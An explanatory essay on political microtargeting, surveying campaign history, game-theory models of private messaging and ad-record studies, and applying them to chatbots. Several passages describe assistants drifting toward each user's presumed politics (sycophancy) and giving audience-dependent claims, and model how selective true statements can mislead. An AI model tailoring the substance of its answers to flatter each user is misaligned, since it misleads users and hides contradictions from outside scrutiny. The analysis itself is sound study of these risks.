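# What research on political microtargeting implies for AI that tailors its claims to each user

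## What microtargeting is and how a chatbot can do something similar

Political microtargeting uses data about individuals to choose which small groups of voters receive which political message. The data may come from public voting records, shopping histories, social media or doorstep conversations, and the message may arrive by post, by phone or in a Facebook feed. The term covers both targeting, which means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring, which means changing the message to suit the recipient. A campaign is targeting without tailoring if it sends the same polling-day reminder only to supporters who often don't vote. It is doing both if it prints five versions of a leaflet for five kinds of household.

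Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot has little need to target users, because they come to it, but it can tailor its answers to them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that a newspaper prints one text for all its readers, whereas an assistant writes an answer for each user, usually in private, and can draw on whatever that user has disclosed. Personalization is any use of information about the user to shape the answer. Much of it is harmless, such as using simpler vocabulary or an example from the user's trade. It becomes a political question when it also changes the substance of the answer.

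### From the pamphlet to the Facebook profile

Campaigns tailored their messages long before they had databases. In the 1960 presidential race, African American churches received two million pamphlets, nicknamed "the blue bomb", in which John F. Kennedy's campaign set out his support for civil rights (Titova, 2025, *Targeted Advertising in Elections*). The campaign could guess what voters cared about from the churches they attended, much as campaigns now do from data.

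After the 2000 election, American candidates built large voter databases out of registration files and consumer information. The political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields collected the direct mail that George W. Bush, John Kerry and their parties sent in the last three weeks of the 2004 race. They counted about 75 issues in it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Candidates emphasize hot-button issues* (2008). Hillygus explained that candidates often take positions in direct mail that they would never express on television, where they cannot pick their viewers. The campaigns were looking for voters in the other party who agreed with their candidate on one divisive issue, although the two researchers had expected them to write mostly to their own base.

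By 2012 both presidential campaigns could test and distribute precisely targeted ads on Facebook, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook* (2012). Barack Obama's campaign also used the site in a way that no advertiser could buy. It asked supporters to authorize an app that scanned their lists of friends, and over a million did so in three months, which gave the campaign potential access to more than 200 million people. Software then chose a handful of friends for each supporter to contact, which was the tool's main function. Ghani's *What can non-profits learn from social media targeting*, a first-hand account by the campaign's data team, calls the tool Targeted Sharing.

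The same campaign also tailored its messages. Callers asked voters to rate their support for the president, talked with them about policy issues and then asked for the rating again. Analysts used these randomized experiments to estimate how likely a conversation about a particular issue was to change each swing-state voter's mind. According to ProPublica's *Everything We Know So Far About Obama's Big Data Operation*, the campaign used these estimates to guide whom it called and which policy messages it gave each voter. One official said the effect of a call lasted about three weeks.

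The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made microtargeting notorious. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it reached the data of up to 87 million people in total. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found the collection deceptive, after a complaint alleged that the app had falsely told users it would not take their names or other identifying information. Kogan's company gave Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million registered American voters, which the firm merged with the voter files and consumer records it already held.

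It is much less clear what the firm achieved with all this. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), went through 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data and found mostly standard methods and freely available software. The firm's predictions were probably far less accurate for people outside its training data, and some of its staff doubted what their leaders were telling the public. The ICO could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, went into which part of a campaign. It also did not find that the firm took part in the Brexit referendum campaign, beyond early enquiries and some analysis of UK Independence Party membership data. Titova and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) both still repeat the claim that the firm was involved. The affair is good evidence that a campaign consultant could easily get hold of personal data,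 but there is little in it to suggest that the resulting ads changed anybody's vote.

### Four levels of tailoring

A speaker can adapt a message to its audience in four ways, and only the last of them changes what the speaker claims.

The mildest form of tailoring is the choice of topic. On openresearch.amsterdam, the introduction to communication scientist Tom Dobber's research on microtargeting by Dutch parties gives the example of a nurse who sees a party's promise on healthcare while a teacher sees one on education. A chatbot does the equivalent when two people ask what is at stake in an election and it starts with hospitals for one and schools for the other.

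Campaigns can also vary what they emphasize. According to another MIT Technology Review article, Cambridge Analytica helped make ads for Thom Tillis's US Senate campaign that emphasized different qualities to different voters. People whom the campaign rated "agreeable" saw a smiling Tillis who would restore common sense in Washington. "Conscientious" people saw blueprints and a line about economic experience, and "neurotic" people saw a soldier and a line about safety. Similarly, if a truck driver and a volunteer for a climate group each asked a chatbot to explain a proposed carbon tax, it could give both the same facts but write three paragraphs on fuel prices for the driver and three on emissions for the volunteer.

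A persuader can give different people different reasons for the same conclusion. Cambridge Analytica sorted gun owners by personality, according to the firm's notes, which ProPublica published. Its ad for "risk-takers" suggested that the Supreme Court could become an enemy to their gun rights. For "go-getters", whom the firm described as upbeat, the suggested keywords were "future" and "hope". Every version defended gun rights. In the carbon tax case, the chatbot would tell both users that the tax is worth having, but it would talk about the household rebate with the driver and the climate with the volunteer.

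At the fourth level, the assertion itself changes. Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle* reports that Germany's Free Democratic Party advertised a state limit on CO2 to Facebook users with "green" interests while telling frequent travelers that it wanted no state measures or bans. A chatbot would do something similar if it told the volunteer that the carbon tax would do more good than harm and told the driver the opposite. This is an audience-dependent claim, meaning an assertion or position that changes with the listener while the question and the facts stay the same. When experimenters reveal different identities to a chatbot and measure how far its position moves toward each user's side, the shift is called mirroring.

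The first three levels are hard to separate (the Tillis ads could pass for a choice of topic). The boundary between the third and fourth matters more, but it is complicated too, because promises can differ greatly without contradicting each other. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2018) gives the standard illustration. A politician shows Alice, whose profile suggests that she dislikes immigrants, an ad about curtailing immigration. Bob, who seems progressive, sees an ad about fighting discrimination against immigrants in the job market. Jobless people read that monthly welfare payments will rise, and people who want lower taxes read that nobody will receive welfare for longer than a year. One government could do all four things, so the politician has misled everyone "without technically lying".

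A useful test is whether the speaker would have to withdraw one of the messages if they were compared side by side. Alice and Bob might both be annoyed by the comparison, but neither ad would have to be withdrawn. The two German climate ads fail the test, at least on their face, which makes them contradictory promises, meaning commitments by one speaker to different groups that cannot all be kept. In an intermediate case, the speaker gives different but true answers to the same question. For example, a candidate who has settled on a tax rate of 20 percent can tell one group "no more than 25" and another "at least 15". Titova describes such a speaker as lying by omission but not by commission.

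When a general-purpose chatbot contradicts itself, it usually gives conflicting statements of fact, judgments about a policy, or accounts of what a party stands for. These contradictions are usually not broken promises, since the chatbot will never hold office. Conflicting accounts of a party deserve attention because they can leave two voters with incompatible ideas of it, even though the party told both of them the same thing.

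### How a chatbot forms a picture of its user

A campaign has to acquire data, match it to names and compute scores before it can send anything. A chatbot can start with no data and learn about users as they mention their jobs, their churches, their children's schools and what annoyed them in the news. In Timoneda's study, scripted users revealed opinions in small talk without naming a party, and Timoneda later asked each system to guess the user's ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems correctly identified the users' general position. Such a guess is an inferred identity, which is what a system concludes about a person's politics, background or traits without being told directly.

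A chatbot can get information about a user in two other ways. Some chatbots have a memory feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, so a remark about a hunting trip in March can affect the answer to a question about gun laws in October. Developers and their business customers can also supply data about the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model before the user's first message. A campaign running its own chatbot could put a voter's age, district and party registration there.

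All three routes give the model text that it processes together with the question. That text can change the answer even if no part of the system contains a profile marked "conservative". An inspector might therefore find no equivalent of the Obama campaign's persuasion scores, even if the answers depend on the user's politics.

Such dependence can arise in two ways. A campaign or company can deliberately instruct an AI to tailor its claims. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote political messages to fit up to nine personal attributes of the reader. A general assistant can also drift toward its user's views without being asked to, because training on human ratings tends to reward agreeable answers. This tendency to agree with a user's stated or presumed views is called sycophancy. Timoneda found that neither OpenAI's published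 rules for its models nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness covers how a system should treat a user whose political identity it has inferred.

The two cases should have different effects. A campaign wants every voter to make the same choice on the ballot. An assistant that drifts toward each user's views, whether liberal or conservative, promotes no particular candidate, so its most likely effect is to confirm what people already think. The remedies also differ, because a regulator can demand to see an instruction and forbid it, but a habit left over from training is not written down anywhere. Some cases fall in between, such as a company that notices the drift and keeps it because users like it. The cases can look identical from outside, because developers disclose only part of how they build these systems and an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

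### What tailoring offers and what people fear from it

One argument for microtargeting is that it saves voters time, since few people read party programmes. *Online Political Microtargeting* compares an election to a market with so many stands that voters visit only a few, and argues that a message on the issue a voter cares about most helps that voter choose well with little effort. Campaigns can also reach people interested in topics too small for a national campaign. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* adds that tailoring may raise participation and interest in matters relevant to minority voters. The Obama team built its Facebook tool because it had no phone numbers for most of the young people it wanted to reach. In countries where turnout tends to be low, advertisers focus more on getting people to vote than on changing their minds, according to *The regulation of online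 political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025). Even the ICO, at the end of its Cambridge Analytica investigation, called digital campaign techniques a positive development because they reach groups that older methods miss.

A chatbot could help users understand more than any leaflet could, because they can ask what a word means or how a budget would affect a particular hospital. These benefits all come from the first three levels of tailoring. A nurse benefits from an answer about hospitals, but gains nothing if the chatbot would have judged the same budget differently for a banker.

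Tailoring also raises three worries, which call for different kinds of evidence. The most familiar is that a speaker who knows the listener may be more persuasive. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this with video ads about policy. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, matching ads to one attribute of the viewer could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best ad, but matching on several attributes added nothing further. This result doesn't settle whether the same limit applies to a chatbot that can argue back.

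The second worry is that voters will come to expect things no government can deliver together. noyb, a European privacy organisation, raised this in complaints over German parties' Facebook ads in the 2021 election, warning that separate promises to separate groups create very different expectations. This can happen even when the promises don't contradict each other. If each voter hears about only one issue, each sees a different one-issue party, and nobody learns how much the party cares about any of its issues. Someone may vote for a party because of its stance on health care, only for the party to trade that stance away in coalition talks because health care mattered more to its partner. Hillygus drew a similar lesson from the 2004 mail, that a winner who has stressed different priorities to different people receives no clear mandate. A chatbot may create such expectations about parties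 that had no part in the conversation.

The third worry is the loss of outside checks. Rivals and reporters can watch a television ad and object to it. A "dark post" on Facebook appears only to the people its sponsor selected, and *Anonymous Groups Targeted Key Battlegrounds on Facebook* (2018), a brief from a University of Wisconsin research project, calls public monitoring of such posts "almost impossible." Still, many people receive the same ad, and a platform can store it in an ad archive (a public database of political advertisements). The ad may also reach someone outside the group it was meant for, an error called mistargeting that campaigns have reason to fear. A chatbot's answer may exist only once, for one reader. That reader can judge whether it seems fair, but can't know that somebody else asked the same question and got the opposite answer. As Timoneda observes, such differences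 exist only across conversations, so finding them means asking the same question many times, as many different people.

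## Formal models of speakers who can address each audience privately

A politician who can speak privately to each group of voters can tell each group what it wants to hear. This may not help the politician, because voters who know about the practice have good reason to stop listening. Economists have studied whether it helps using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, and their answer depends largely on whether the speaker can lie.

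### Cheap talk to two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models about the simplest case possible. A speaker knows which of two things is true, and two listeners don't. The speaker makes a claim, each listener picks one of two actions, and the speaker gains or loses from each action. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that making it has no direct effect on the speaker's gains or losses, it binds nobody, and the listeners can't check it. The listeners understand the speaker's incentives, so they believe a claim only if the speaker would have no reason to make it falsely.

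We can add numbers to one of their examples, a politician with liberal and conservative constituents. Suppose she privately either favors or opposes a carbon tax. Supporters and opponents of the tax will each back her if they think she agrees with them. Backing from the group she really agrees with is worth 20 to her, perhaps because genuine allies stay loyal longer, and backing from the other group is worth 10.

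When she is alone with the supporters, she will say she favors the tax whether or not she does, since that earns her 20 or 10 instead of nothing. The supporters can work this out, so they ignore her. The same thing happens when she is alone with the opponents. But in public she can win over only one group. If she favors the tax, she earns 20 by telling the truth and 10 by lying, so she tells the truth and everyone can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

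The table shows the speaker's gain from honesty in this case and two others. The gain is what she gets if listeners believe the truth, minus what she would get if they believed the lie. Listeners can trust her if the gain is zero or more whichever thing is true. When she speaks publicly, her gain is the sum of the gains from the two audiences.

| Case | What is true | Gain from honesty with audience A alone | With audience B alone | With both in public |
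|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | She favors the tax | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| Mutual discipline | She opposes the tax | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| One-sided discipline | Either | +25 | −15 | +10 |
| Subversion | Either | +10 | −15 | −5 |

In one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest with A and deceive B in private, but A matters more to her, so she is honest with both in public. In subversion, B matters more, and her temptation to deceive B keeps her from being honest even with A in public. For example, a referee may write a less honest letter of recommendation if the candidate will read it. But a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will always be honest in public too, because her gains from honesty with each audience add up.

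The numbers in the table come from a laboratory test in Battaglini and Makarov (2010), *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, in which 48 Princeton students played these games for money, with "heads" or "tails" as the hidden fact. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in threes, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. If a sender tells the truth half the time, the message carries no information. In the two private games behind mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43 and 63 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when the same two conflicts were combined in public. Under one-sided discipline, truth-telling to the receiver whom senders had reason to deceive rose from 72 percent in private to 92 percent in public. Subversion was weaker than the theory predicts. Truth-telling fell from 97 percent in private to 80 percent in public,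 rather than to the predicted 50.

Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons between a private game and its public counterpart. Senders behaved as predicted in all ten and receivers in eight. The most telling exception was in one-sided discipline, where the receiver with conflicting interests acted on the public message only 17 percent of the time, although it was nearly always true. These receivers seem to have considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, who was keeping the sender honest. Such mistakes became rarer with practice, but senders still seem to become honest in public before receivers notice.

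With only two possible facts, a speaker reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the fact be any number between 0 and 1. Each listener's bias is the difference between the response that suits the listener and the one that suits the speaker. In private, the speaker talks to each listener as if the other didn't exist. In the paper's main example, she talks in public as if to a single listener with the average bias. If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, she can't credibly say anything in private, but she can be completely honest in public because the average is zero. If they are 0 and 1/2, she can tell the first listener everything in private, but the average of 1/4 is large enough to make anything she says in public uninformative.

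Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that the speaker does better in public than in private when the audience is moderate on average but polarized. She can often convey still more by combining a public statement that commits her with private messages that add detail. A party that publishes its program and has a chatbot explain it to individual voters would be doing roughly this.

### How true statements can win an unwinnable election

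If voters are rational and a campaign can say anything without penalty, it gains nothing by privately telling groups with opposing goals what they want to hear. Titova found that a campaign can gain a great deal from private messages if its statements must be true but may be vague.

In this model, a challenger's policy is a point x on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the status quo is at 0. The challenger knows x, but voters know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. The challenger can tell a group that x lies in any range, however wide, as long as the range contains x. Left voters' ideal policy is −0.2, right voters' is 0.4, and the challenger needs the support of both groups to win.

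A voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the voter's ideal point v. Approving x rather than the status quo therefore gains the voter

−(x − v)² + v² = −x² + 2vx.

For left voters this is −x² − 0.4x, which is positive only when x is between −0.4 and 0. For right voters it is −x² + 0.8x, which is positive only when x is between 0 and 0.8. With full information, the two groups would never both prefer the challenger.

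A public message cannot win over both left and right voters either, because it gives everyone the same beliefs about x. Since the −x² term always counts against the challenger, left voters approve only if they expect x to be negative on average, and right voters only if they expect it to be positive. The one exception is a policy of exactly 0, which has zero probability on a continuous line, so the challenger's chance of winning with public messages is zero.

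Now let the challenger speak to each group privately. Left voters learn whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and nothing else. If it is, their expected gain from approving is proportional to

∫ (−x² − 0.4x) dx from −0.4 to 0.2 = [−x³/3 − 0.2x²] = −0.0107 − (−0.0107) = 0.

The part of the range to the left of zero is worth about 0.0107 to them, and the part to the right costs them exactly as much. They are just willing to approve. Right voters learn whether x is between −0.4 and 0.8, and the same calculation with their own formula gives

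∫ (−x² + 0.8x) dx from −0.4 to 0.8 = [−x³/3 + 0.4x²] = 0.0853 − 0.0853 = 0.

They too are only just willing to approve. Both groups approve whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2, an interval of length 0.6 on a line of length 2, so the challenger wins 30 percent of the time. No equilibrium gives the challenger a higher chance of winning, and some give a lower one.

Suppose the challenger's policy x is −0.3. The challenger tells left voters that x is "between −0.4 and 0.2" and right voters that it is "between −0.4 and 0.8". Both statements are true, but right voters then help to elect a challenger whose policy is much worse for them than the status quo. If x is 0.1, left voters would have refused their support had they known. The challenger has lied by omission, because each group hears a true range that extends toward its own side.

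This works only because challengers can't lie. A challenger at 0.5 can't tell left voters that x is between −0.4 and 0.2, so voters who hear that message learn something about the challenger's position. If challengers could lie, all of them would send the winning message and voters would learn nothing from it. Titova concludes that targeted cheap talk can't swing such an election, and that campaigns gain from selective evidence and facts that voters can easily verify. Fact-checking is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because a fact-checker would pass both messages.

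Publishing every message removes the advantage. Once right voters see what left voters heard, they know that x is at most 0.2. The midpoint of the remaining range is −0.1, so they reject the challenger. Titova therefore recommends publishing all campaign ads, as ad archives now attempt to do. But this only works if voters learn before the election what the other group heard. They will not if nobody reads the archive or if the ads are released too late. Facebook, for example, released 1,433 targeted ads by the Vote Leave campaign in 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum.

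Targeting makes a difference only when the winner needs voters from both sides. If the left voters or the right voters have a majority on their own, the challenger can win with a public message, and if most voters want exactly the status quo, no message works. When the winner does need both sides, polarization makes targeting more likely to succeed. If the right voters' ideal point moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises from 30 to about 34 percent, because these voters dislike the status quo more and will accept a vaguer promise. Although the right voters have moved right, the set of winning policies moves left. Right voters now tolerate policies as far left as −0.5, and the challenger can use these to please the left voters.

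### Why private messages are also easier to plan

Another group of models, known as Bayesian persuasion, lets the speaker randomize between messages as well as send vague ones. The speaker commits in advance to a rule for which message to send in which circumstances. The voters know the rule and use it to update their beliefs correctly.

Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, describe an election with seven voters in which the speaker's candidate needs four votes. The situation is A, B or C, each equally likely. Voters 1 and 2 gain 1/2 by voting for the candidate in situation A and lose 1 by doing so in B or C. Voters 3 and 4 have the same payoffs, except that they gain in B and lose in A or C, while voters 5 and 6 gain in C and lose in A or B. Voter 7 always prefers the candidate.

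With private messages, the speaker recommends the candidate to the three people who benefit and to one of the other four, picked at random. Voter 1, for example, always gets the recommendation in situation A and gets it a quarter of the time in B and in C. After receiving it, voter 1 should assign A a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The expected gain is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, which is just enough for voter 1 to comply. The same is true of the other voters, so the candidate always gets four votes and wins.

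The candidate never wins with public messages. Voters 1 and 2 need to believe that A is at least 2/3 likely, and voters 3 and 4 need to believe the same of B. No shared belief can satisfy both pairs, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1, so the candidate can get at most three votes. The private scheme succeeds because it misleads only one voter each time and varies unpredictably which one.

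In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) studied how hard it is to find the best scheme for an election of any size. For private messages, they found a method that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computation stays manageable as the number of voters grows. For public messages, they proved that no such method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable result unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A public message has to shift every voter's beliefs at once, so changing it to win some voters may lose others.

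This result concerns the worst case, and it protects voters less than it may seem to. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example with three possible situations and three voters, each of whom likes the candidate in a different situation. The speaker can publicly and truthfully rule out one situation that hasn't occurred. That persuades the two voters whose good situations remain possible, so the candidate wins every time without any private messages. Castiglioni and Gatti showed that relaxing the requirements slightly, for example by lowering the number of votes needed, makes efficient approximations for public messages possible. They also remarked that writing privately to every voter may be impractical in a large election, but chatbots have largely removed that obstacle.

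### Testing the assumptions

These results assume that voters know what the speaker wants and draw the right conclusions from it, but real people are more trusting. When Battaglini and Makarov ran the two private games behind mutual discipline in the laboratory, receivers took the message at face value 81 and 85 percent of the time, although it carried little or no information. Titova's 30 percent is the most that a truthful challenger can get from rational voters. A liar whom everybody believes could win every time by telling left voters "−0.2" and right voters "0.4".

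Titova also assumes that people vote to express a preference, so their satisfaction depends on which option they voted for. The right voters in the example break even over the whole range from −0.4 to 0.8, but the challenger takes office only when x is at most 0.2, and over those policies they lose 0.12 on average. Most of the good outcomes that persuaded them lie above 0.2, where the left voters block the challenger. If the right voters cared only about the result, and voted as if their own vote would decide it, they would notice this and refuse to support the challenger, whose chance of winning would fall to zero. With any expressive motive at all, the challenger would again have some chance. The assumption is reasonable in a national election, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result, but doubtful in a committee of five.

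Two further conditions are that the groups do not share what they are told and that only one candidate can target. Titova notes that in earlier models, when both candidates can target equally well, all the information comes out and people vote as if they were fully informed. A campaign's gain comes from having better data or technology than its rival.

All these models also assume that voters know who is speaking and what the speaker wants. Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer dropped that assumption in a newer experiment, reported in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*, with 432 participants, most of them students, at a laboratory in Vienna. An "interest group" that knew the true state of the world sent messages, which could be false, to two majority voters and one minority voter with opposing interests. The group shared the majority's interests two times out of three. In the baseline for the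 main comparison, voters received private messages from a group whose side they didn't know. In the other conditions, the messages were public, the voters knew the group's side, or both.

Banning private messages on its own backfired by one measure. When the interest group was on the majority's side, the party that was better for most voters won 72 percent of the time without the ban, and the ban cut this by 20 percentage points. But this measure counts it as a loss when better-informed minority voters vote for what suits them, which the ban was expected to cause, among other effects. Revealing the interest group's side raised the figure by 16 points. Doing both raised minority voters' earnings by about a quarter and majority voters' by about an eighth, and the wrong party won less often whichever side the interest group was on. Knowing the speaker's aims seems to help voters at least as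 much as hearing the same message as everyone else.

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so this paragraph is inference. A campaign's own chatbot fits Titova's model fairly well. It serves one goal, it can learn a voter's views in conversation, and expressive voting remains plausible in a national election. A cautious campaign would also want it to say only true things, while choosing which ones to mention. The assumption that audiences are separate fits less well, because journalists and rival campaigns can pose as voters and publish what the chatbot tells them. The assumption that voters are rational fits worst, because the theory requires them to know how the chatbot chooses what to tell each person. They don't know this, although it helps that they know whose chatbot it is.

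The assumption of a single goal doesn't hold for a general assistant. It has no candidate to elect and no coalition to assemble, so the 30 percent has no counterpart. It would have one if the company secretly favored a candidate, and users would then be in the same position as the Viennese voters who didn't know the sender's side. Users also can't be expected to reason like Titova's voters, since most don't know what the assistant would say to someone else. An assistant also isn't limited to true statements, because language models make mistakes.

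The older model of cheap talk comes closer. An assistant whose training rewards agreement resembles a politician who wants every listener's approval regardless of the truth. If it would have agreed with the truck driver about the carbon tax in any case, the driver learns nothing about the tax from its agreement, and a driver who understood this would ignore it. Giving everyone the same answer would introduce some mutual discipline, because an answer that flatters the driver would annoy the climate volunteer. But in Farrell and Gibbons's model, this produces honesty only if the truth is also worth something to the speaker. If developers rewarded only approval, and one group's approval counted for more, the common answer would lean toward that group.

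## Records of what campaigns told different voters

Many campaigns talk to different voters about different things, but researchers and reporters have found very few campaigns that clearly contradict themselves. According to The Markup's *How Facebook’s Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides*, people began to worry about conflicting promises in the mid-2010s, but few examples have surfaced in elections. The Markup's reporters compared Facebook ads that advertisers aimed at liberals and at conservatives between June 2020 and March 2021.

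One reason they gave is that few political advertisers address partisans of both sides, and those that did were mostly ballot-measure campaigns and trade groups. A candidate who advertises only to likely supporters has little reason to promise other voters the opposite. Even in the article's ballot-measure example, the ads differed only in emphasis. A Florida group called All Voters Vote wanted to open party primaries to people who weren't registered with a party. Its ads told liberals that "every voter" would get a say and conservatives that "every American taxpayer" would.

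Maintaining several messages is also hard work. Bridget Barrett, who researched political communication at the University of North Carolina, told The Markup that most companies don't split their messages by politics because consistent branding is difficult enough for one audience. Ridout, Neumann and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Platform Convergence or Divergence?* that much research has found campaigns' messages to be similar across platforms, although theory predicts that they should differ. A chatbot, by contrast, writes each answer afresh, so varying its message takes no extra work but keeping it consistent does.

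### Different topics for different voters

Most of the variation in the ad records is in the choice of topic, the mildest form of tailoring. Before the 2019 European elections, Dutch parties advertised policies and pledges on Facebook, but much of this information reached only small segments of the public. Many voters therefore never saw some of what a party was offering to others. These offers did not necessarily conflict, but a party can drop a promise more easily when fewer people would notice.

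In *A Consistent Picture?*, Haßler, Wurst and colleagues (2024) compared what German parties posted on Facebook during the 2021 federal campaign with what they paid to promote. The researchers hand-coded 1,029 ordinary posts, 1,197 sponsored posts and 2,643 ads. In ordinary posts, parties concentrated on the issues that voters already associate with them. In paid material, most parties highlighted social policy, including some that aren't known for it. Someone who followed one of these parties and someone who saw only its ads could easily disagree about its priorities. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, a German state media regulator, found in its analysis of the same campaign that some ad content went only to particular groups, such as women.

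American campaigns had divided their audiences in a similar way in 2012. They used online display ads to persuade undecided voters and to ask existing supporters to get involved.

None of this shows how often campaigns contradict themselves. *Issue ownership in the online campaign for Dutch general elections* notes that few studies have examined the content of online political ads, and that those few either focused on the United States or were narrow in scope. Evidence is even scarcer for the 2016 Brexit referendum, because Facebook had no public ad library then. *Can online political targeting be rendered transparent?* (2022) used the library to study later ads about Brexit and found signs of microtargeting, but only "at a coarse level of detail".

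A first look at the library in 2019 also found no sign that German parties were showing different content to different groups, according to the European Data Journalism Network's *How parties court voters online*. Data that volunteers collected two years later suggested otherwise.

### The German climate ads

In April 2021 the satirical German TV show ZDF Magazin Royale asked its viewers to install a browser extension made by Who Targets Me, a British transparency group. The extension recorded the political ads each volunteer saw on Facebook, along with information about how the advertiser had targeted them. According to PPC Land's *Microtargeting practices raise privacy concerns ahead of snap election*, the investigation covered 134,000 ads and 17,451 users between April and September. Every party in the German parliament was using microtargeting, and noyb later based privacy complaints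 on the data. Because the volunteers were not a representative sample of Germans, their data can prove that an ad existed and reached somebody, but not how common such ads were.

The best-known finding is the pair of climate ads mentioned earlier. The Free Democratic Party (FDP) promised "green" users state-mandated CO2 limits and told frequent travelers that it opposed "state measures, restrictions, or bans". Schulze's bachelor's thesis, *Microtargeting im Kampf um junge Wähler* (2024), adds that the travelers' version offered innovative solutions and creative approaches instead. Schulze also observes that the two messages are not mutually exclusive.

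This objection is fair, and it makes the case less clear. A government can cap total emissions, sell permits up to that cap and let companies decide how to reduce their emissions, without banning any flights. On this reading, the two ads describe two halves of one policy and differ only in emphasis. But a cap is a state measure and a restriction, so a party that rejected all such measures couldn't impose one. Whether the FDP would have had to withdraw an ad depends on how literally we take the second one. noyb took it literally, and wrote in 2025 that some parties' ads had suggested that a vote for one party was a vote for "diametrically opposed policies". The FDP ads are still the best candidate for a contradictory promise in these records, and they sit somewhere between the second and fourth levels of tailoring.

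The FDP also ran an unusual number of ads. Researchers at the University of Mainz (2021) described it as flooding Facebook and Instagram with very cheap ones. According to Schulze, the Mainz team counted 701 different ads and posts, in 2,838 versions, by the main parties and their leading candidates in three weeks of the campaign. The FDP accounted for 124 of the originals and 899 of the versions, or about seven versions of each original, compared with between three and four for the other parties. But an ad bought again for a new audience counts as another version, so the 899 versions may contain no more than 124 different messages.

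Some of the German cases involved targeting with no sign of tailoring. The federal labor ministry, led by a Social Democrat, aimed its Facebook ads at people interested in the Social Democratic Party. When the reporters asked, the ministry called this an "error".

By the 2025 election, some parties had begun to choose audiences indirectly, for example by targeting fans of bands popular on the right, according to noyb. In *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting*, a working paper on that election, Repp (2026) argues that the picture of data-heavy voter profiling is increasingly outdated, particularly where regulation is tight. An advertiser may no longer need detailed profiles to send different messages to different groups.

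### What Exxon told liberals and conservatives

The Markup found 18 ExxonMobil ads aimed at liberals and 15 aimed at conservatives in New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers contribute the ads they see on Facebook to the Observatory, along with any explanation Facebook gives for showing them. Exxon told liberals about carbon capture, which it presented as a way to put carbon back into the ground, and about its help with mass-producing a mask. It told conservatives that oil and gas was "THE engine that powers America's economy" and that pipelines keep energy affordable, and it asked them to help stop "unnecessary regulations".

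The reporters thought many of these ads implied contradictory attitudes to the urgency of climate change. But Exxon could have shown the quoted ads side by side without having to withdraw any, because a company can develop carbon capture and oppose regulation at the same time. Kert Davies, the director of the Climate Investigations Center, told The Markup that the company wanted "social license", meaning public acceptance of its business. If Davies is right, Exxon was giving two audiences different reasons for the same conclusion, which is the third level of tailoring. The cable company Comcast similarly told liberals about internet access for low-income children and told conservatives that it was the "#1 employer of veterans".

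A chatbot could produce both descriptions of Exxon without saying anything false, by fairly summarizing a different half of the evidence for each user. Both groups of Exxon's readers at least knew who had paid for the ad and could take that into account.

### How senators answered both sides on immigration

Ad records show only the versions that somebody happened to capture. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoided this problem by prompting the statements they compared. In 2007 the US Senate debated a comprehensive immigration reform, which failed when its supporters lost a cloture vote, a vote to end debate. The researchers arranged for each of the 100 senators to get two letters from constituents, one in favor of reform and one against. All letters on the same side were identical, so any systematic difference between the replies to the two sides should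 come from the constituent's opinion.

The senators answered constituents who disagreed with them as often as those who agreed, and were equally likely to tell both groups how they had voted. The rest of the letter varied with the constituent's view. A senator who had supported the reform would admit this to an opponent, but would also be more likely to bring up amendments that put more money into border security. A senator who had voted against it would say so to a supporter of immigration and then mention efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. Grose and colleagues call this compensating. Senators could also reinforce, by giving constituents who already agreed with them more evidence that they agreed.

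Chipman (2015), in *Neil Malhotra*, reports that some senators sent essentially the same letter to both people, but most tailored their replies. The researchers concluded that senators present themselves differently to different audiences "without being openly dishonest". On the four levels, this is a difference of emphasis, because the stated vote stayed the same and only the supporting material changed.

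The researchers then gave ordinary people either a tailored or an untailored example of these letters. Tailoring made readers more likely to support the senator, especially if they disagreed with the senator's vote. The researchers also asked readers how the senator had voted, which every letter stated openly. Nearly everyone who had read an untailored letter answered correctly, compared with roughly half of those who had read a tailored one, according to Malhotra.

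That result weakens the idea that tailoring is harmless as long as the speaker's position stays fixed. If readers do no better than guessing, the letter has taught them about as much about the vote as if it had never mentioned it. Every sentence in the letter may have been true, yet many readers came away believing that the senator had voted the other way. A change of emphasis can leave two audiences with opposite beliefs about a speaker, as we would expect a change in the claim itself to do.

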